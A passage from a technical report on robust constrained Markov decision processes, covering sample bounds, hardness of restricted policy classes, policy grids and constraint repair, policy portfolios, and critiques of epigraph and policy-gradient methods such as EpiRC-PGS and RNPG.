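This holds for all stationary policies at once, deterministic or randomised. The distance $\delta$ shrinks like $\tfrac12\sqrt{|S|/N}$ for $|S|$ states, so the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The ten-state arm with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ needs about 2 million transitions for each of the 40 pairs, or 80 million in all. This is manageable with a fast simulator.

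The team still has to solve the robust constrained MDP it has estimated. The oracle does this, so the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate reflects the difficulty of learning the problem but excludes the computation needed to solve it.

### A smaller class can be harder to search

Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, show that searching a smaller class of policies can make the best response harder to find. They start from a handful of base policies, such as controllers that an expert considers safe. Their class contains every policy that draws one of these at random at every step, with the same weights throughout, whereas the mixtures above draw once per episode. Finding the best weights is NP-hard, even with a single known model and no constraints, and so is finding weights that come arbitrarily close to the best. Over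 all policies, the same problem is solvable in polynomial time.

Their proof turns a graph into an MDP. Every node of the graph gets a state and a base policy. In the first step, the agent moves to the node whose policy it has drawn. In the second, it draws again and pays a cost if the new policy belongs to the same node or to a neighbour. With weights $w$ and the graph's adjacency matrix $G$, the expected cost is proportional to

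$$w^\top(I+G)\,w.$$

By a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the minimum of this expression is 1 divided by the size of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Finding that size is NP-hard.

In a graph of three nodes in a row, the middle node is joined to both ends. The two end nodes have no edge between them, so the minimum is 1/2, and a weight of 1/2 on each end achieves it. Equal weights on all three nodes give 7/9. If the agent draws only once per episode, it uses the same node twice, so the cost is 1 whatever the weights. An unrestricted policy can go to one end node first and then choose the action of the opposite end, which gives a cost of 0.

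The restriction is a problem because it ties states together. The agent could otherwise pick the best action at each node separately, but with shared weights, a change that helps at one node can hurt at another. The correction terms in the robust best response tie states together in a similar way. Banijamali and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for the case where the base policies' occupancy measures overlap substantially. The algorithm searches combinations of these measures, which change with the transition model.

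An ordinary MDP is a robust constrained MDP with a single model and a multiplier of zero, so finding a best response within such a class is also hard. The same caution applies to any class in which a few shared parameters determine the behaviour in many states, such as neural networks.

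## Replacing an infinite set of policies with a finite grid

A team that cannot compute best responses could try replacing the infinite class of policies with a finite grid. Two randomised policies that differ very little should have almost the same robust values, so a fine enough grid might approximate the whole class. Everything that works for a listed set of policies, including the linear program for the best mixture, would then work for the grid. Such a grid is called a cover, meaning a finite set of policies such that every policy in the class lies within a stated distance of one of them.

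A short literature search found no published cover for robust constrained MDPs, though it may have missed one. The nearest result is in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), which constructs a cover of the randomised policies for a robust problem without constraints. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) constructs a cover of softmax policies for a problem with constraints but only one model. The count of grid policies below comes from Yang and colleagues, and the value bound combines standard results. The repair of the constraint and the numerical examples are original to this report.

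### How much the value can change

To measure the distance between two policies, add up the absolute differences between their action probabilities in each state and take the largest of these sums. If this distance is $r$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$|V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi')|\le\frac{r}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound follows from switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ one step at a time in a fixed model. An agent that follows $\pi$ for $t$ steps and then $\pi'$ differs in only one choice from an agent that switches after $t+1$ steps. The total reward from that choice onwards lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so changing the choice changes the expected total by at most $r/(1-\gamma)$, and discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t$. Summing over all $t$ gives the bound. Because it holds in every model, it also holds for the policies' lowest values over any uncertainty set, rectangular or not. The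 same argument applies to utilities between 0 and 1.

The proofs of Yang and colleagues contain the one-step version. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a bound in terms of a policy's parameters for contamination sets, with the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

To first order, the bound is loose by at most a factor of two. Policies at distance $r$ differ by moving only $r/2$ of the probability from some actions to others, so one can halve the right-hand side but not reduce it much further. Suppose the arm earns 1 per step while it holds a rod, and nothing after it lets go. At $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that never lets go has value 10. A policy that lets go with probability 0.01 at each step is at a distance of 0.02 from the first and has value 9.17. The loss is 0.83, compared with a halved bound of 1.

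### Counting the grid policies

In a single state, a randomised choice among $|A|$ actions has $|A|-1$ free probabilities. Pick points in this space one after another, each at least $r/2$ from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every possible choice is then within $r/2$ of a chosen point. The last action probability follows from the others and adds at most another $r/2$ to the distance. Balls of radius $r/4$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $1+r/4$. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+4/r)^{|A|-1}$ points. A policy makes one such choice in each state, so the whole grid has at most

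$$\Big(1+\frac4r\Big)^{|S|(|A|-1)}$$

policies. Yang and colleagues state the bound with the larger exponent $|S||A|$, but their proof also works in $|A|-1$ dimensions and gives the smaller one.

For the ten-state arm with four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10. A value error of 1 requires a radius of 0.01, and the bound is $401^{30}$, or about $10^{78}$ policies. (The published exponent would give $10^{104}$.)

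| Problem, with 4 actions | Radius | Bound on grid policies | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, $\gamma=0.9$, error 1 out of 10 | 0.01 | $10^{78}$ | 180 |
| The same with error 0.1 | 0.001 | $10^{108}$ | 249 |
| 10 states, $\gamma=0.99$, error 10 out of 100 | 0.001 | $10^{108}$ | 249 |
| 100 states, $\gamma=0.9$, error 1 out of 10 | 0.01 | $10^{781}$ | 1,798 |

Nobody can evaluate such a list. A computer that had evaluated a billion policies per second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4\times10^{26}$. Arranging the grid more cleverly would not help. With four actions, the action probabilities within distance $r$ of a given point fill at most a fraction $20(r/2)^3$ of the space for one state. Any cover of radius 0.01 therefore needs at least 400,000 points per state, or $10^{56}$ policies. Even the halved bound, which allows a radius of 0.02, requires at least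 $10^{47}$ policies.

The number of samples needed, however, grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, provided that the team evaluates every policy on the same data. At 95% confidence, the logarithmic factor in Hoeffding's inequality is 7.4 for the reward and utility of twenty controllers and 184 for the grid, so about 25 times as much data is enough for all $10^{78}$ policies. If the uncertainty set is a total variation ball, the team doesn't need the grid to bound the estimation error, because the earlier bound on the error from an estimated model holds for every stationary policy at once.

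Yang and colleagues use their cover to bound the number of samples, and never list its members. They need it only when the uncertainty set is independent between states but not between actions, because the best robust policy may then have to randomise. When the set is also independent between actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, so they count only the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. For balls in the L1 distance, their sample bound is larger by a factor of $|A|$ when the set is independent only between states. With a constraint, counting deterministic policies is not enough, because the best policy may have to randomise even when the set is independent between both states and actions.

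The logarithm of the cover's size stays moderate only while the class is simple. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) studies constrained problems with one unknown model, whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Its proofs build a finite cover of the value functions that can arise during learning. Earlier work perturbed the policy slightly before every update to keep the multipliers stable, which made the class more complex and the cover larger. Its regret and constraint violation grew as $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes. The 2026 algorithm removes the perturbation and reduces both to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. It must also cap the multiplier, because otherwise the logarithm of the cover's size could grow like $d^2K$ instead of $d^2\log K$.

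With continuous states the exponent is infinite, so the count is uninformative. One option is to discretize the states first. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) bounds the resulting loss in terms of the number of grid points, for constrained problems with a single model. For robust problems without constraints, *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids grids over both states and policies. Its uncertainty set consists of blends of finitely many simulators, and its method finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best from about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, apart from the error of approximating value functions.

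### Repairing the constraint

A grid policy close to a feasible one can fall just short of the utility threshold $b$. Suppose we replace each policy in the best feasible mixture, which has reward $v$, with the nearest grid policy. A mixture's robust values are averages over its policies, so each changes by at most the grid's error $e$. The new mixture has a reward of at least $v-e$, but its utility may be as low as $b-e$.

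Slater's condition supplies the remedy: a policy with utility at least $b+x$ for some margin $x>0$. If the agent draws this safe policy with probability $w$ and the grid mixture otherwise, the utility is at least

$$(1-w)(b-e)+w(b+x)=b-e+w(e+x).$$

This reaches $b$ when $w=e/(e+x)$. For an error of 0.5 and a margin of 2, the weight is 0.2, so the safe policy runs in one episode out of five. The same weight corrects violations of several constraints at once if the safe policy meets all of them with margin $x$. The team should add the safe policy itself to the list, because its nearest grid neighbour might have a margin of only 1.5, which would raise the weight to 0.25.

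The repair costs reward. If the safe policy earns $D$ less than the best mixture, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{e\,(x+D)}{e+x}.$$

With an error of 0.5, a margin of 2 and the largest possible $D$ of 10, the total loss is 2.4. Reducing it to 1 requires an error of 0.18, which raises the bound on the grid size from $10^{78}$ to about $10^{100}$. If the margin were only 0.1 and the error were 0.5, the safe policy would run in 83% of episodes.

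This mixture shows that a good feasible mixture exists on the grid. If someone could write down the linear program, solving it would give a mixture at least as good, so the team wouldn't have to build this one.

### What goes wrong without mixtures

The repair works because utility rises linearly as the weight of the safe policy grows. If the agent must use a single stationary policy, there may be no such path, because the set of feasible policies can be disconnected.

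Here is a small example with two possible models. An episode has one or two decisions, each between actions a and b, and there is no discounting. The agent doesn't know which model applies, and it has no memory.

| First decision | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | A second decision follows: a gives utility 0.9, b gives 0 | The episode ends with utility 0.9 |
| b | The episode ends with utility 1 | A second decision follows: b gives utility 1, a gives 0 |

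The reward is 1 if the first action is a, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.9. Always choosing a gives utility 0.9 in both models and reward 1. Always choosing b gives utility 1 in both models and reward 0, so Slater's condition holds with a margin of 0.1.

Every other policy close to "always a" violates the constraint. For example, choosing a with probability 0.99 each time gives a robust utility of 0.891. The optimum is therefore an isolated feasible policy, and a grid that misses it contains no feasible policy nearby. Shifting the action probabilities further towards b does not restore feasibility. When the probability of a is 0.9, the robust utility falls to 0.82 because the agent often makes two choices that don't match.

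The usual fix is to solve the problem with a slightly stricter threshold, which Kitamura and colleagues say in a footnote makes strict constraint satisfaction straightforward. The resulting policy does meet the original constraint if the stricter problem is feasible. But the reward guarantee is then relative to the best policy under the stricter threshold, which can be far worse than the best policy under the original one. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.91 lowers the best reward of a single policy from 1 to about 0.10. A mixture that draws "always a" with probability 0.9 and "always b" with probability 0.1 meets the stricter threshold exactly and earns 0.9.

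The two models in this example do not form a rectangular set, since the same unknown fact governs both decisions. Enclosing them in a rectangular set would not help, because the adversary could then combine the worst parts of each, and every policy would have a robust utility of 0.

### Gridding the multipliers instead

Most of the $10^{78}$ policies are redundant. With one constraint, a policy's robust reward and utility define a point in a 10-by-10 square. If we divide the square into unit cells and keep one policy from each occupied cell, we keep at most 100 policies, and every policy is within 1 of a kept one in both values. The grid is so large only because we don't know in advance which policies to keep.

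Multipliers are one way to find useful policies. For a safe policy with margin 2 and rewards worth at most 10, the best multiplier is at most 5. Suppose the team computes a best response for each of the multipliers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, to just above 5. The best mixture of these fifty-odd policies meets the constraint and earns within 1 of the optimum, because the list includes responses to multipliers just below and just above the best one. The response to the lower multiplier has a utility no higher than the threshold, and the response to the higher multiplier has a utility no lower than it, so some mixture of the two has a utility equal to the threshold. At the best multiplier, the Lagrangian value of each response is at most $0.1\times10=1$ below the optimum, and when the utility equals the threshold, the Lagrangian value equals the reward.

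The grid method handles both constraints and model uncertainty, but it needs exact best responses, and no efficient general method is known for computing them in the robust problem. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds one policy at a time by best response, also handles both and has the same limitation. It chooses its multipliers as it goes, which is a large advantage when there are many constraints, because the grid has about $50^m$ points for $m$ constraints.

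With a single known model, best responses are easy to compute, and using a finite grid is a well-established way to bound the number of samples needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) takes its union bound over a finite set of multipliers instead of over policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends such a bound from the individual policies to their mixtures, using the same averaging as the constraint repair.

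Other work refines the grid or applies it to something other than policies. *Policy Zooming* (2024) adaptively discretises a class of deterministic policies, for problems without constraints or an uncertainty set. Ganguly and Ghosh discretise the remaining utility budget, which is a single number, rather than the policies.

### A prior in place of a count

A method can also handle an infinite policy class without a grid by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the class. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) does this for a linear system with known dynamics, where an adversary may choose the costs and disturbances. Against $N$ policies, its regret over $T$ rounds, which is its total cost minus that of the best policy in hindsight, grows as $\sqrt{T\log N}$. For an infinite class, the relative entropy between a comparison distribution and the prior replaces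 $\log N$.

If the comparison distribution is the prior restricted to a region of probability $p$, its relative entropy is $\ln(1/p)$. With $N$ equally likely policies, restricting the prior to one policy gives a relative entropy of $\ln N$, as before. But under a continuous prior, a single policy has probability zero, so the relative entropy is infinite. Xu therefore uses a comparison distribution concentrated near the policy and adds a term for the difference in cost between the nearby policies and the policy itself.

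For the ten-state arm, suppose the prior draws the action probabilities uniformly and independently in each state. For any target policy, take the distribution that moves the target a fraction 0.005 of the way towards a policy drawn from the prior. All of its draws lie within 0.01 of the target, and its relative entropy to the prior is $30\ln200$, or about 159. The logarithm of the grid's size was 180, so a uniform prior is only a small improvement. A prior helps more when it reflects what the team already knows. If the team splits half of the prior equally among twenty trained controllers, each has probability 1/40, and the relative entropy for competing with any one of them is only $\ln40$, or about 3.7.

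Xu's result does not cover utility constraints or uncertain dynamics. The same substitution works in the multiplicative weights method for listed sets. Because that method uses Lagrangian values, a prior could in principle handle robust constraints too. Every round would then require averaging robust values over the whole 30-dimensional class, weighted by an exponential of past Lagrangian values, and this average has no simple formula. Xu's finite cover of linear controllers has a similar difficulty. It gives regret that grows only logarithmically in $T$ when costs are strongly convex, but the algorithm need not be computationally efficient.

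### Small portfolios of policies

In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) keep a small portfolio of policies and choose among them after deployment, when the agent has observed some of its real environment. They judge a portfolio by its robust regret, which is the largest difference, over all models, between the value of the best policy for the model and that of the portfolio's best policy in the same model.

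The introductory example is an actuator with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. A calibration $c$, set in steps of one eighth, succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single choice, $c=1/2$, has a regret of 1/4. Three evenly spaced calibrations reduce the regret to 1/16, and five reduce it to 1/64.

A mixture draws its policy before the true model is known, and its guarantee averages the policies' separate worst cases. A portfolio's regret instead assumes that the agent already uses the best policy for the true model, and leaves out any losses while the agent identifies that policy.

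This makes portfolios hard to certify. A team can evaluate each policy in a mixture separately with the robust recursion if the uncertainty set is rectangular, but for a portfolio it has to find a model in which all the policies do badly at once. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a given portfolio meets a regret target is complete for $\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether polynomial conditions hold for all real numbers. Complete problems for this class are at least as hard as any in coNP, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. The result holds even for deterministic policies, rectangular sets and models without cycles. Finding a good portfolio of at most $k$ policies is harder still for general uncertainty sets with linear boundaries. Its exact difficulty for rectangular sets is open, though it is already hard for $k=1$.

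Checking only the extreme models isn't enough either. In one of their examples with a single uncertain probability $x$, the difference in value between two policies is $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. This difference is zero at the extreme models, $x=0$ and $x=1$, but reaches a maximum of $7-4\sqrt3\approx0.07$ at $x\approx0.54$.

In practice, Engelen and colleagues place the grid over models rather than policies. Their test problems, drone flights in wind and the cooling of a data centre, each have two uncertain parameters. They divide each parameter's range into ten bins, which gives 100 cells, and the optimal policy at the centre of each cell becomes a candidate. The smallest drone problem has $7^{95}$ deterministic policies, but the grid leaves at most 100 to consider. The program then evaluates every candidate on every cell, groups those with similar regrets, and keeps one from each group.

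| Policies kept | Regret, largest drone problem (values up to 100) | Regret, data centre (values up to 2,080) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

Building the portfolio took at most 46 minutes on a laptop. The regrets are the largest found among 1,000 randomly chosen models, averaged over three runs, so they aren't guaranteed upper limits, and other models could give higher regret. In the data-centre problem with ten policies, about half of the runs had identified the best policy after 10,000 trial episodes, although the policy they recommended by then was nearly as good.

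Their theory and experiments concern a single reward without utility constraints, and low regret does not ensure that a policy meets a safety threshold. While learning, the agent may try a policy that violates a constraint in the true model. A team can prevent this by admitting only candidates whose own robust utility meets the threshold. Every episode then satisfies the constraint in expectation, whichever policy the agent tries, as long as each episode starts afresh and the true model lies in the uncertainty set.

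## Searching all randomised policies directly, without mixtures

A grid needs so many policies because nothing guides the choice of its points. A local search starts from one randomised policy, computes its robust values, and shifts its action probabilities a little in whichever direction helps. Three published methods do this for finitely many states and actions, and each returns a single stationary policy. Robust policy evaluation is enough to check that policy afterwards. It is much harder to know whether a far better policy exists elsewhere, and the guarantees on this are weaker than stated in the papers.

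Kitamura and colleagues avoid mixtures for two reasons. First, a mixture requires storing every past policy, which is often infeasible with large neural networks. Second, they argue that Zhang and colleagues wrongly equate the value of an averaged policy with the average of the policies' values. This criticism is correct when the policies' action probabilities are averaged, but a mixture that draws one policy for each whole episode does have the average value.

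### How a policy gradient gets stuck

The policy gradient records how fast a policy's value changes as the probability of each action rises. In a fixed model $P$ it is

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi,P}}{\partial \pi(a|s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi,P}(s)\,Q^{\pi,P}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$, and $Q^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and following $\pi$ afterwards. A projected gradient step adds a small multiple of these numbers to the action probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid policy. In an ordinary MDP, such steps lead to the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability. For a robust value, the search uses the gradient in the policy's current worst model.

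The Lagrangian adds a reward gradient from one worst model to a utility gradient from another, so the search can get stuck at a worse policy. In the two-state example of home and away, a policy that tries to leave with probability $x$ has robust reward $16/(8+3x)$ and robust utility $2x/(8+x)$. At a multiplier of 2.7, always trying to leave has the highest Lagrangian value. But at $x=0$ the reward falls at a rate of 0.75 while the utility times the multiplier rises at only 0.675, and a search that starts at any $x$ below 0.22 ends at "always stay", where the Lagrangian is lower by 0.055. If the chance that an attempt to leave succeeds were known, reward and utility would add up to 2, so the Lagrangian would rise or fall steadily with $x$ and the search would not get stuck.

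The loss can be much larger. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for every discount factor there is a problem with just two models in which some policy is better than all nearby policies but falls short of the best Lagrangian value by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is 18.6, on a scale where values reach 100. For a suitable threshold, this happens at the optimal multiplier. In their construction, one model is always worst for the objective and the other for the constraint. Starting from a policy that takes the second action everywhere, a small shift to the first action improves the objective and worsens the constraint by the same amount. The gradients therefore cancel, even though switching completely to the first action would improve the Lagrangian value.

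### The epigraph form

Kitamura and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a maximum. They set a target $y$ for the reward and ask whether any policy reaches it and also meets the constraints. With rewards and utilities in place of their costs, the largest shortfall of a policy is

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,y-V_r(\pi),\ \max_i\big(b_i-V_{c_i}(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

A target is attainable exactly when some policy has $\Delta_y(\pi)\le 0$, and the best feasible reward is the highest attainable target. Optimisation theory calls this the epigraph form. It is equivalent to the original problem and does not need strong duality. Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, looks for the highest target by bisection:

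1. Take the midpoint of the interval that contains the best reward, which at first runs from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the target.
2. For $T$ steps, find the largest shortfall, compute the gradient of that one value in its own worst model, and take a projected step to reduce the shortfall. Keep the policy with the smallest $\Delta_y$.
3. If that policy has $\Delta_y\le 0$, continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
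4. After $K$ rounds, return the policy for the final target.

This works well for home and away with a utility threshold of 1/9. The reward shortfall grows with $x$ and the utility shortfall shrinks, so their maximum has a single lowest point, where the two are equal. The targets 1 and 1.5 pass, 1.75 fails, and 1.625 and 1.6875 pass. The remaining interval, from 1.6875 to 1.75, contains the optimum of 1.7, and ten rounds in total would narrow it to a width of 0.002.

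The stated theorem needs neither a rectangular uncertainty set nor Slater's condition. It assumes that

- subroutines return robust values and their gradients with errors of order $\varepsilon^2$;
- the uncertainty set is finite, or is compact with gradients that vary continuously across it;
- every state has a positive starting probability.

The conclusion is that about $\log(2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon))$ targets, with a number of steps of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for each, give a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible reward and of every threshold. The constants are enormous. Dividing the paper's operation count for finite uncertainty sets by the cost of one evaluation leaves

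$$\frac{D^4\,|S|^3\,|A|^3}{(1-\gamma)^{14}\,\varepsilon^{4}}$$

steps, where $D\ge 1$ measures how far the visits to a state can exceed its starting probability. For the ten-state arm at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is at least $6\times10^{22}$. In their experiments, the researchers used between 1,000 and 10,000 steps per target.

### A trap in the epigraph form

The theorem also relies on the claim that every local minimum of $\Delta_y$ is a global minimum. A small new example contradicts this claim. In each episode, the agent chooses between actions a and b, and sometimes makes a second choice. There is no discounting.

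| Choice | Paid at once | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| First a | Utility 0.9 | Either a second choice, or the end with reward 1 |
| First b | Reward 1 | Either a second choice, or the end with utility 1 |
| Second a | Reward 0.9 | The end |
| Second b | Utility 1 | The end |

The adversary chooses what follows each first action, separately for a and b, so the uncertainty set is rectangular. If the agent picks a with probability $x$ at the first choice and $z$ at the second, its robust values are

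$$V_r=1-x+0.9\,xz,\qquad V_c=0.9\,x+(1-x)(1-z).$$

"Always b" has a reward and a utility of 1, while "always a" has 0.9 for both. With a target and a threshold of 0.95, every small change to "always a" increases the largest shortfall. Making b more likely as the second choice lowers the reward. Making b more likely as the first choice lowers the utility unless the second choice is b at least 90% of the time, and choosing b second that often would cut the reward to 0.09. A search that starts at "always a" therefore rejects the target, even though "always b" exceeds it by 0.05.

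Discounting doesn't remove the trap, because larger later rewards can offset the discount. Giving the other states small positive starting probabilities doesn't remove it either, because all policies at a small fixed distance from "always a" are worse than it by at least a fixed amount. Starting the search with equal probabilities for each action happens to work here. But if the agent had nine identical copies of action a, equal probabilities would put 90% on a, and the search would end in the trap.

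The cause is the same conflict as in the Lagrangian. Where the two shortfalls are equal, a step that reduces one can increase the other. Such a point is stationary if some weighted sum of the two gradients gives no direction of improvement. These gradients come from different models. The claim is correct with a single model, because the weighted sum is then the gradient of an ordinary value. It is also correct for a rectangular uncertainty set without constraints.

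For finite uncertainty sets, the stated bound is unlikely to hold for any search method. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies $m$ clauses of three variables each. It can be encoded with a state for each variable, where the actions are "true" and "false", and a model for each clause. In a clause's model, the agent visits the clause's three variables in turn and earns 1 as soon as one choice satisfies the clause. If a satisfying assignment exists, the corresponding policy earns 1 in every model. If none exists, any assignment a policy randomly chooses violates at least one clause, so some clause is violated with probability at least $1/m$ and the policy's worst-case value is at most $1-1/m$. Finding a policy within $1/(3m)$ of the best would therefore show whether the clauses can be satisfied. Since the stated bound is polynomial in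 all the relevant quantities, it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

This argument uses a non-rectangular set with many models, so an efficient method may still exist for rectangular sets with a few constraints. For those sets, the trap shows only that this search can fail. But the rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations quoted earlier for searching all randomised policies is not established for the robust constrained problem.

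The experiments are consistent with this. Kitamura and colleagues generated random problems with five constraints and compared the methods over ten random seeds in three settings. The first had five models, seven states and four actions. The second had five states, three actions and a ball of models in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The third had a single model. EpiRC-PGS quickly found a feasible policy with a low cost in all three. The Lagrangian method found no feasible policy in the KL setting, and averaging its policies' action probabilities failed with five models. The researchers knew the true optimum only in the single-model setting, from a linear program, and EpiRC-PGS came close to it. In the robust settings, EpiRC-PGS found good feasible policies, but the experiments can't establish how far these are from the best.

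### One maximum in place of the bisection

Ganguly and colleagues remove the outer loop. In terms of rewards, and with $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, their robust natural policy gradient method (RNPG) solves one problem:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{H-V_r(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_i\big(b_i-V_{c_i}(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ gives lost reward much less weight than a constraint violation. Setting $\lambda=2H/\varepsilon$ keeps the first term below $\varepsilon/2$, so no policy that violates a constraint by $\varepsilon$ can be optimal. The solution also earns at least as much as the best feasible policy. For home and away with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 40. The solution misses the threshold by 0.007 and earns 1.717 instead of 1.7.

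At each step, the algorithm finds the largest term and improves the corresponding value. To do this, it multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q$ comes from the worst model for that value. After $T$ steps, the algorithm returns the best policy it has found.

The paper has two theorems with different rates, because $\lambda$ depends on what the user knows:

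| | Optimal policy has a known margin $\xi\le 1$ | No margin assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor $\lambda$ | $2H/\xi$ | $2H/\varepsilon$ |
| Accuracy needed in the combined objective, $\varepsilon/\lambda$ | $\varepsilon\xi/(2H)$ | $\varepsilon^2/(2H)$ |
| Number of updates | Order $\varepsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ | Order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Allowed violation | None | $\varepsilon$ |

The number of updates grows with the inverse square of the accuracy in the second row. The headline rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ needs the known margin, which the algorithm also adds to every threshold. Without the margin, $\lambda$ itself grows as $1/\varepsilon$, and the rate becomes $\varepsilon^{-4}$. This probably explains why the later paper by Ganguly and Ghosh credits earlier work with only $\varepsilon^{-4}$. (The first theorem also prints a factor of $H^2$, but inserting $\lambda$ into the proof gives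 $H^4$, as in the second theorem.)

The faster rate applies to a narrow class of problems. If the optimal policy meets every constraint with a margin, all nearby policies are feasible too and none has a higher robust reward, so the policy is a local optimum of the robust reward alone. For a rectangular uncertainty set in which every state has a positive starting probability, such a local optimum is global, because any worse policy can be improved by shifting probability to a better action in some state. The constraints then don't lower the best achievable reward. The earlier objection to the margin assumption, made for a single model, therefore extends to the robust problem. When the constraints do lower the best achievable reward, only the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ theorem can apply.

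Both theorems make two further assumptions. One is that $\gamma\,p(s'|s,a)\le\beta\,p_0(s'|s,a)$ for some $\beta<1$ and every model $p$ in the set, where $p_0$ is the nominal model. This means that no probability may exceed its nominal value by a factor of $1/\gamma$, which is much stricter than Ganguly and colleagues' explanation that the nominal model should not rule out anything that can happen. At $\gamma=0.99$, a push that fails 30% of the time in the simulator may fail at most 30.3% of the time in the worst case. To allow 40%, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.75.

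The other assumption is that a single policy minimises the combined objective from every starting state. The home and away example violates this assumption, because an agent that starts away immediately collects a utility of at least 1 and so does best never to leave home again, whereas an agent that starts at home has to leave sometimes. The proof also requires the optimal policy to do at least as well in every state on whichever single term is currently the largest. This is stronger than the assumption, which only compares the maxima, so the two theorems are not fully proved even under their own conditions.

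### Does bisection fail under noise?

Ganguly and colleagues object that bisection works only if the robust values are exact. They are right about the algorithm as printed, although the theorem by Kitamura and colleagues appears to refute the objection. The theorem bounds the final error by $2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+2^{-K}H$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error of the inner search and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error of the evaluation.

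The isolated optimum example from the discussion of grids shows why. "Always a" earns 1 and has a utility exactly at the threshold of 0.9, while every other feasible policy earns about 0.11 or less. For a target of 0.5, the smallest possible shortfall is zero. Even a tiny upward error makes it look positive, so the bisection rejects 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.125, and settles near 0.11. The final error is about 0.89, no matter how small the upward errors are.

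To fix this, the algorithm should accept a target if the estimated shortfall is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ instead of zero, and return the last accepted policy. Every attainable target then passes, and the returned policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{est}}+2^{-K}H$ of the best reward and of each threshold. If the errors are random, enough samples make the bounds hold with high probability for all tests at once. This change doesn't help the inner search escape a trap.

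The experimental case against bisection is also weak. Ganguly and colleagues compared the methods on four small problems, with these results for the bisection at $\gamma=0.99$:

| Problem and requirement | RNPG: reward, constraint value | Bisection: reward, constraint value | Seconds, RNPG and bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swim, cost at most 42.5 | 102.1, 42.2 | 121.2, 48.1 | 49 and 229 |
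| Random problem, utility at least 90 | 208.1, 98.7 | 100.6, 108.3 | 78 and 316 |
| Frozen lake, cost at most 52.5 | 109.2, 39.2 | 60.3, 57.7 | 160 and 561 |
| Garbage collection, cost at most 52.5 | 172.2, 22.1 | 142.5, 55.6 | 177 and 400 |

RNPG met every requirement, while the bisection missed three of the four. But the bisection made only 100 updates for each of its ten targets, a tenth or a hundredth of what its inventors used. On the frozen lake and in garbage collection it was worse on both reward and cost, which suggests that the inner search had not converged. Each method made 1,000 updates in total, so the bisection itself can hardly explain its longer running times.

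The reward figures are also puzzling. In three of the problems, the listed rewards are at most 1 per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, yet RNPG's figure is above 100 in all three. The listed limit for river swim is 42, which RNPG's cost of 42.2 would violate. The team used $\lambda=50$ throughout. With $H=100$, this corresponds to $\varepsilon=4$, so the theory would allow a violation of 4 even if its assumptions held.

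### Switching between reward and constraints

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, uses neither multipliers nor a combined objective. It builds on CRPO, a method for a single model that improves a violated constraint if there is one and the reward otherwise. CRPO tends to oscillate around the boundary of the feasible set and keeps no record of the best feasible policy. RRPO adds such a record, $d_0$, and a tolerance $\delta$. In each round it computes all robust values of the current policy and then does one of three things:

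- If some utility is below its threshold by more than $\delta$, it takes a step to raise that utility.
- If the utilities pass but the reward is below $d_0$ by more than $\delta$, it takes a step to raise the reward.
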